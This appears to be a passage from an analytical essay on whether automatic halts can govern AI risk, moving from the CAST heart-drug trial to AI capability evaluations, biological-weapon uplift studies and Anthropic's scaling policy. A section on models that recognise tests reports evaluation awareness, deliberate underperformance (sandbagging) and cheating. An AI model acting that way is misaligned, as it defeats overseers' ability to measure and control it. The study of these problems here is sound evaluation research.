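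The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first sponsored a pilot study, which divided 502 patients among four drugs and a placebo, according to a trial record at Washington University in St. Louis. The pilot confirmed that encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the beats, and found no major toxicity. But with about 100 patients in each group, it had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths. At the death rates the full trial later found, a group of 100 would have had about eight deaths on a drug and three on placebo, a difference with a *z* of only 1.5.

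The full trial, known as CAST, began enrolling in June 1987 and aimed to randomise 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, knowing what they were taking. Those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% on a drug could enter the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to that drug or a matching placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already responded well by the surrogate measure. The primary endpoint was death from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

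The investigators designed the trial to test only for benefit. Before enrolment started, the monitoring board (CAST's name for its data monitoring committee) tightened the standard of proof for benefit. It also recommended an equally strict boundary for harm, but called it advisory because the members did not want to be bound by it. DeMets and Friedman write that the board did not expect the boundary for harm to matter.

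In September 1988, the board looked at early results for 1,147 patients. To keep its members objective, they were shown the groups only as Drug X and Drug Y. Three of the 576 patients on X had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on Y. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the number the investigators expected by the end of the trial, so the board left the labels in place and planned to meet again in six months.

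The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly tally, and in late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap had grown. On 2 March, the board learned on a conference call which group was which. The members asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. The board met again on 16 and 17 April and confirmed that the results for the three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm. It recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, told the institute the same day, and had the investigators informed the next day.

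The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures behind that decision. They had randomised 1,727 patients, of whom 1,455 were in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. Over an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
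| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

This amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. Once late reports were in, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) counted 63 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs, and 26 among 743 on placebo (*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so a stopping rule based on those would have missed the danger.

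The surrogate had predicted the opposite of what happened. Patients with fewer premature beats died less often, and the drugs reduced the beats. If the beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, as Prentice's fourth condition requires, deaths should have fallen. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way. Before the trial, doctors had a harm model that specialists found convincing and a strong correlation supported, but nobody had validated it.

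A count of deaths, with a boundary for harm already in place, exposed the error. It is less clear that the board's discretion helped. DeMets and Friedman note that the September 1988 figures, 3 deaths against 19, would also have crossed the boundary. An automatic rule would therefore have stopped the trial seven months earlier. But the September count was incomplete. With the late reports added, it would have been 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary, so an automatic halt would have been the correct decision but based on incomplete data.

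The shape of the boundary mattered at least as much as who applied it. By the rough method above, 33 events against 9 gives a *z* of 3.7. The investigators by then expected about 300 such events in total, so 14% had occurred. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have let the trial continue, because it would have required a *z* above 5 at that stage. The board's boundary was evidently much less strict early on. A threshold that protects well against false claims of benefit can be a poor one for halting harm, and a rule borrowed from trials for use on AI would need to be suited to halting harm.

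The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue with a new design, because few patients were taking the drug and its early results were slightly favourable. In the original design, every patient took an active drug during the initial tryout. Deaths in that period seemed higher than expected, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. The new design gave half the patients a placebo for those first two weeks. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during that period and 3 on placebo. The difference did not cross the boundary, and the board voted to continue. Three months later the count was 15 to 3 and the chance of finding a benefit in the main trial had dropped below 10%, so the board recommended stopping. The final count was 17 to 3.

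An automatic halt in April 1989 might have spared some of these patients, because the boundary that the results crossed then applied to all three drugs together. But stopping moricizine would have gone against the evidence available at the time, and doctors might have continued to believe it was safe. DeMets and Friedman describe the general problem as a balance between protecting the patients in a trial and producing evidence strong enough to change what doctors do elsewhere.

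Trial results, like the limits on reactor fuel, hold for the conditions that were tested, and they can also mislead people who apply them more broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions that the trial had not covered.

### Which of these conditions exist for catastrophes

CAST could test a harm model within two years because it had many patients, a control group and outcomes that appeared within months. Some heart patients die whatever they take, so without the control group the extra deaths would have been easy to blame on the disease.

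For a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack, the most obvious obstacle is that successful attacks are too rare. In the earlier invented example with ten attempts a year, successful attacks would rise from an average of one a decade to two at the risk limit. Expected *z*, calculated in the same rough way, would reach 1.96 only after about 115 years of observation with the model and another 115 without it. The groups, their methods and the defences against them would all have changed long before then.

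A control group would also be hard to find. Developers release a model to much of the world at once, and comparing attacks before and after its release could not separate the model's effect from other changes. Outcomes might arrive within months, but a halt based on them would come after the event it was supposed to prevent. The CAST board could accept some deaths in the trial to prevent many more outside it, but nobody could justify accepting an attack that might kill thousands for the same purpose.

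Randomised trials of AI help in biology can meet all three conditions, with participants, a control group and quick results, because they measure success at a task instead of the catastrophe itself. Task success is therefore a surrogate endpoint, and checking it against Prentice's second and fourth criteria would require data on actual attacks.

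## Why AI test scores can understate what a model can do

An AI model that completes a task in a test can do it, at least under the test's conditions. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too soon. Most flaws in a capability test lower the score, so the score is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement that is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is premise 3 of the argument against automatic AI halts.

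Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance, using methods such as prompting, tools, extra training and extra computation. The elicitation gap is the ability that this work misses. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited that ability.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

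The wording of a question can change a model's score, and wording that works for one model may not work for another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. With the same wording, one model could answer well while another did little better than guessing. A tester who used one fixed set of questions would have underrated some models without knowing which.

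Tools can affect a model's score more than wording can. Most AI agents run inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools such as a web browser and organises its work into steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three scaffolds, on 139 questions that required web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer. Each model had three attempts at each question.

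On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the software's structure may not explain the whole difference. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because an outside user can change the tools too.

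Starace also cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of real software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. The model would have crossed a 50% threshold only with strong elicitation.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of raising that cap. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They ran each model ten times on every task, and in half of those runs they told the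 model whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
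| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Still, no single correction would work for every test, because in the table a much larger budget raised mathematics scores substantially but barely changed medical advice scores. Newer models also usually scored higher at large budgets, so a budget cap that hid little of an old model's ability may hide more of a new one's.

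The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

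AISI has nonetheless used the 2.5-million cap in its regular measurements, though it acknowledges that the cap and a simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could manage. The capped figure is useful for comparing models under the same conditions but is a poor estimate of what someone with more money could do with them.

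Repeated attempts raise scores too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in 5 attempts and an 88% chance in 20. These higher figures matter if the user can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see whether an attempt worked, but in other fields the evidence may arrive weeks later or not at all.

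### Fine-tuning and improvements found after release

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model a specialised skill or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A low score on the public version of a model may reflect those refusals, which a determined user might get around. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), developers should give some outside evaluators access to such a version if one exists.

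In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed fine-tuning, prompting, tools and other ways to improve a finished model. They estimated that, for most of these techniques, developers would have needed over five times as much computing power in training to get the same benefit. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, coding models were trained further on puzzles they had generated, and the smallest model improved by more than it would have with 22 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

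Later work with much stronger models has supported their general point. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that matched much larger ones after researchers found a better way to combine its attempts at an answer. Google's Big Sleep system, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw in 2024. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Such scaffolds can be cheap, and anyone can copy a published design.

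These cases show that people keep finding ways to get more from a model after its developer has finished testing it. To correct a score, a developer would need to know how far outside users have exceeded its best test result, and these cases don't provide that figure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. In the main part of their study, Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test record scored higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's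 older models.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise when prompted. It is still unclear whether models notice tests unprompted and act on it. There is some evidence that they notice. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. Models that do not write out their reasoning almost never mention being tested, but this is weak evidence that they haven't noticed.

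The worry for capability scores is that a model may deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. Testers can usually reduce the error from a tight token budget or a poor scaffold by working harder, and they can watch the score rise as they do. But a model that was holding back might score the same with more tokens and better tools, and testers could mistake that score for the limit of its ability. Even so, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, and developers can't use the recognition figures to work out how many points to add to a score.

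### Scores that are too high

Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a test's questions and answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. The questions Starace used have public answers, and he did not run a planned check on questions with hidden answers. This affects his comparison between scaffolds less, because each model faced the same questions every time, but the absolute scores could be too high. Li and colleagues add that a model that detects it is being tested may use that information to cheat.

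Generous conditions can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they were not. Real users usually can't give that feedback, because they are asking the model for an answer they don't know. The researchers also scored each run by its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. Test tasks may also be easier than real ones, for example if nobody is defending the network that the model attacks.

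A low score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did not see the test questions in training and the test conditions are no easier than those a real user would face. Testers can check for contamination fairly easily by writing new questions, keeping the answers private and seeing whether the score drops. Finding out how much a test understates ability is harder, because they have to discover a better way of using the model.

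### Setting an alarm below the danger level

The usual remedy for understated scores is a safety buffer, which means setting the warning threshold below the score that would be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommended this in 2023. METR (2024) suggested a margin to cover later improvements by the developer and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone stole the model. The EU code now requires developers who sign it to include a margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the code does not specify a size.

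Suppose a model scores 40% in a developer's test and better elicitation could raise this to between 50% and 75%, an elicitation gap of 10 to 35 points. Suppose also that a model is dangerous if a determined user could get it to score at least 70%, and that the gap has the same range for models with other scores. To catch every dangerous model, the developer must allow for the largest gap and set its alarm threshold at a test score of 70 − 35 = 35%. If better elicitation multiplied scores instead of adding to them, the threshold would be similar, about 37%.

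The rate of false alarms depends on how likely each gap is. A model that scores 40% is dangerous only if its gap is at least 30 points. If every gap between 10 and 35 points is equally likely, the chance of that is 5 in 25, or 20%, so four out of five alarms at this score would be false.

| Test score | Possible score with better elicitation | Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance that the alarm is false |
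|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45–70% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 40% | 50–75% | 20% | 80% |
| 45% | 55–80% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60–85% | 60% | 40% |
| 55% | 65–90% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 70–95% | 100% | 0% |

If models' scores were spread evenly between 35% and 60%, half of the alarms in that range would be false. A false alarm would be more likely for a developer who tested one model continually during training, because the alarm would sound as soon as the score reached 35%, when the model was almost certainly not yet dangerous. If the alarm were moved up to 50%, only one in five alarms between 50% and 60% would be false, but it would miss the 30% of models scoring between 35% and 50% that were dangerous.

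Contamination would make the false alarms worse. If it added 5 points to every score, a model with a true test score of 30% would set off the 35% alarm, even though the best elicitation could raise its true score to only 65%.

A developer could make false alarms less disruptive by responding to the first one with a short pause and more thorough testing. If the second round raised the score from 40% to 55%, and the developer could show that at most 10 points of ability remained hidden, the model would be below 70% and work could resume. The developer could write this procedure down in advance, but it would still rely on a credible limit on how much ability remained hidden.

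### Why the error is harder to bound than a sensor's

Engineers can check a pressure sensor against a more accurate instrument, but evaluators can check a test of a model's ability only against other tests, which also fail to draw out everything the model can do. A sensor also works the same way during calibration as in use, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

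A developer might instead collect the gaps found in past models and use them to predict the gap in the next model. The statistical method behind reactor margins works this way, but assumes future errors will come from the same range of conditions as the tests. With AI, the next model may respond differently to the same scaffold, and users may apply techniques that did not exist when the earlier models were tested. The gap may also be growing. AISI's 2026 study found that, for models released in the year before the study, progress on hacking tasks looked about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

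Testing until the score stops rising takes a lot of compute. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to a model's success rate on its hacking tasks. If each doubling added 3 percentage points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt would add about 13 points, and another 13 would take a billion tokens. A score that has levelled off may still rise under a different method. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, but the share of runs with an answer above a fixed mark rose by 14 points when the models could submit more than once.

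It is also unclear how to combine the separate sources of error. The root-sum-of-squares method used for reactor instruments doesn't apply, because better prompts, tools and budgets all push the score in the same direction. Adding the gains together could overstate the total, since two techniques may help with the same tasks. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gains overlap but had too little data to estimate how much.

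A more manageable goal is to estimate what a particular kind of attacker could get from the model. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly try to estimate this instead of a model's absolute limit. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits it to matching its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it is worried about, though the reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test team does not have to be more skilled than every user. To match a terrorist working alone, it needs comparable skill and time, and it can read the same published techniques.

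This approach is much less convincing for attackers with resources that the testers lack. A government might combine a model with classified data on pathogens or a stock of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues think the resulting gain is very hard to estimate because access to such material is restricted.

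## Biological weapons: from knowledge tests to laboratory trials

In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Its evidence included test scores, specialists' attempts to misuse the model, and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. Other researchers have since tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Performance in a laboratory is closer to the harm than a test score is, but it is still far from an attack.

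### The steps from a model to an attack

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to want to kill many people, learn what to do, acquire practical skill, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. The release then has to cause casualties. A harm model would have to estimate how much an AI model changes the chance of each step.

| Step | Evidence about the effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse that developers detect, and intelligence assessments |
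| Knowledge | Question-and-answer tests and planning trials |
| Practical skill | Laboratory trials |
| Materials | Planning trials, on paper only |
| Production | Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, in part |
| Release | No direct test |
| Casualties | No direct test, though past epidemics show the possible scale |

If an AI model doubles the chance of success at one step, the number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily double. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers acquire the practical skill for that step and half of those complete every later step, so 5% succeed overall. An AI model then raises the share who acquire the skill to 20%. If half of the newly skilled people also complete the later steps, overall success doubles to 10%. But people who needed help with the skill may be worse at the later steps. If only one in ten of them completes those steps, overall success rises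 to 6%. A laboratory trial could measure the rise from 10% to 20% perfectly without showing which case is true.

Tests of a model don't measure people's intent to cause harm, and other evidence of that intent is limited. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, describes such attacks as rare and their casualties as limited. In September 2026, the company announced it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Intent is hard to judge in such cases because harmful and legitimate research can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic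 components of snake venom.

A mistake at Anthropic produced some evidence about intent. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later searched them with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors do not represent likely terrorists, though, and most of the conversations were short. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The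 models' abilities had not changed, so a capability threshold could not have reflected the difference.

### Anthropic's threshold and the safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background. The 2025 version also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. "Significantly" is as open to dispute as "meaningfully" was in OpenAI's early threshold.

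Under the 2025 policy, a model that reached the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers, and security meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model. Less capable models stayed under lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much more people achieve with a model than with other available resources. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the test groups had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

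The control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points), 1.70 times the control score. Those with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points), 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times the control score, or 70%.

An automatic rule that compared 2.53 with 2.8 would have left Opus 4 under the lighter safeguards. Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for it. Anthropic could have written a rule in advance that included an allowance for error, like the one in a reactor setpoint, and this rule would have separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 just as the company's judgement did. With the full error added, Opus 4's score rises to 76%, above the threshold, and Sonnet 4's rises to only 53%, below it. The rule would have allowed for uncertainty in the trial's scores, but not for any elicitation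 gap.

The connection between these scores and real attacks is much weaker. The rubric measures plan quality, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical mistakes. If one such mistake is enough to stop an attack, the plans had almost no chance of success despite their higher scores.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days trying to get the models to help them with known biological weapons. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Sonnet 4 had improved on earlier models, but not enough to increase the harm.

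Question-and-answer tests were less useful for setting a threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialist questions with images, human experts score 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stayed under ASL-2, scored 39.7%, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 48.3%. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that beating experts on this test makes a model dangerous, and it reports the scores only to track the trend. It does use a threshold for some longer virology tasks, in which a model has to work through a whole process. On one of these, where the threshold is 0.8, Sonnet 4 scored 0.64 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.91.

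In the February report, Anthropic was still very uncertain about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. It did not know how skilled attackers would be. Experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. The tests also used safer tasks in place of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's account of the threat assumed that a non-expert would need a model's help over weeks or months, and the company had less confidence in its safeguards if a single session would be enough.

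Anthropic also relied on the Opus 4 results when assessing later models. Uplift trials are expensive, so Anthropic reserved them for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2 and did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. According to its April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic later ran two uplift trials for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

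### Novices in a laboratory

A trial of planning does not show whether novices could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

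The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The main outcome was success at the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

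Four novices with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that access to the models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times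 as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. With an unaided success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, by a standard approximation.

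The interval is wide enough to change the result in the earlier invented example, which assumed ten attempts a year, a 1% chance of success without AI and a limit of 0.1 extra successes. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, it adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, which is well within the limit. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it adds 0.16 and exceeds the limit. At the bottom, it slightly reduces the number of successful attacks. All three figures assume that AI would change the chance of a successful attack by the same ratio as in a harmless laboratory task, and there is no evidence for that.

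The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt would be by supplying the laboratory and materials, keeping the tasks separate and simplifying the DNA assembly. Other features of the trial may have limited how much the models helped. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, they could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Still, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

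Results from on-screen tasks have been very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of them.

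The lower bound of Zhang's interval is just above the upper bound of Hong and colleagues'. The two studies measured different things, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But a developer who used on-screen results to predict laboratory success would have expected a far larger effect than Hong and colleagues found. Both measures are surrogates for an attack, and on-screen accuracy is one step further removed from it than laboratory success.

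### The zone of ambiguity

Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. They gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

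Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and said biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

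In this situation, the effect of an automatic rule depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must stop unless it can show that the risk is low, the rule takes effect once a model passes the easy tests. If the developer must stop only when someone shows that the risk is high, the rule may take effect too late or never, because newer models have already replaced the ones tested in each trial.

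Anthropic took the first approach with ASL-3. This was practical because the safeguards turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost and the company could keep selling the model. Applying the same approach to a halt would be much more expensive if the alarm were false.

Anthropic had already moved away from prespecified tests. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which a model might become dangerous. A year later, the company acknowledged that in one area it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The October 2024 version of the policy replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its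 most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

### What happened to the commitment to pause

Firstpost's report that Anthropic had removed its requirement to pause training referred to version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives a more detailed account. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language but did not lower any existing safeguards.

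Under the first version of the old commitment, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It also promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that it calls "highly capable":

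- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches their protections.

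"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the policy's separate threshold for automating AI research, so no level of biological ability can trigger either delay by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but the decision is entirely at its discretion.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It added that ambiguous evidence made it harder to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it might be unable to meet some of the higher security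 requirements alone.

These reasons need different remedies. A validated harm model would reduce the ambiguity and might make governments easier to persuade. It would not solve competition, because a company that knew exactly how dangerous its model was could still fear falling behind if it stopped.

Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any requirement to pause that depends on a developer's own reading of unclear results, but it is a better reason to have someone else take the measurement than to drop the requirement.

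They first reacted negatively to the change, largely because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger, whereas a published report of high risk would attract less attention. They warn that other companies might weaken their policies too, and argue that Anthropic should do more to promote regulation if competition is the problem. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the regular Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0, though these still depend mainly on Anthropic's assessment of itself.

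*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is more critical of changing thresholds as models approach them. Mowshowitz expects developers to revise a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed the threshold. He thinks Anthropic's recent release decisions were good on the whole, but he argues that a commitment has to hold even when the company thinks a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise no one could risk making them strict, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them in response to a pending event.

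### Where the threshold stands

Anthropic's website listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, as current on 2 December. The policy has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic treats its most capable models as having reached the threshold for known weapons, and continues to develop and release them with safeguards.

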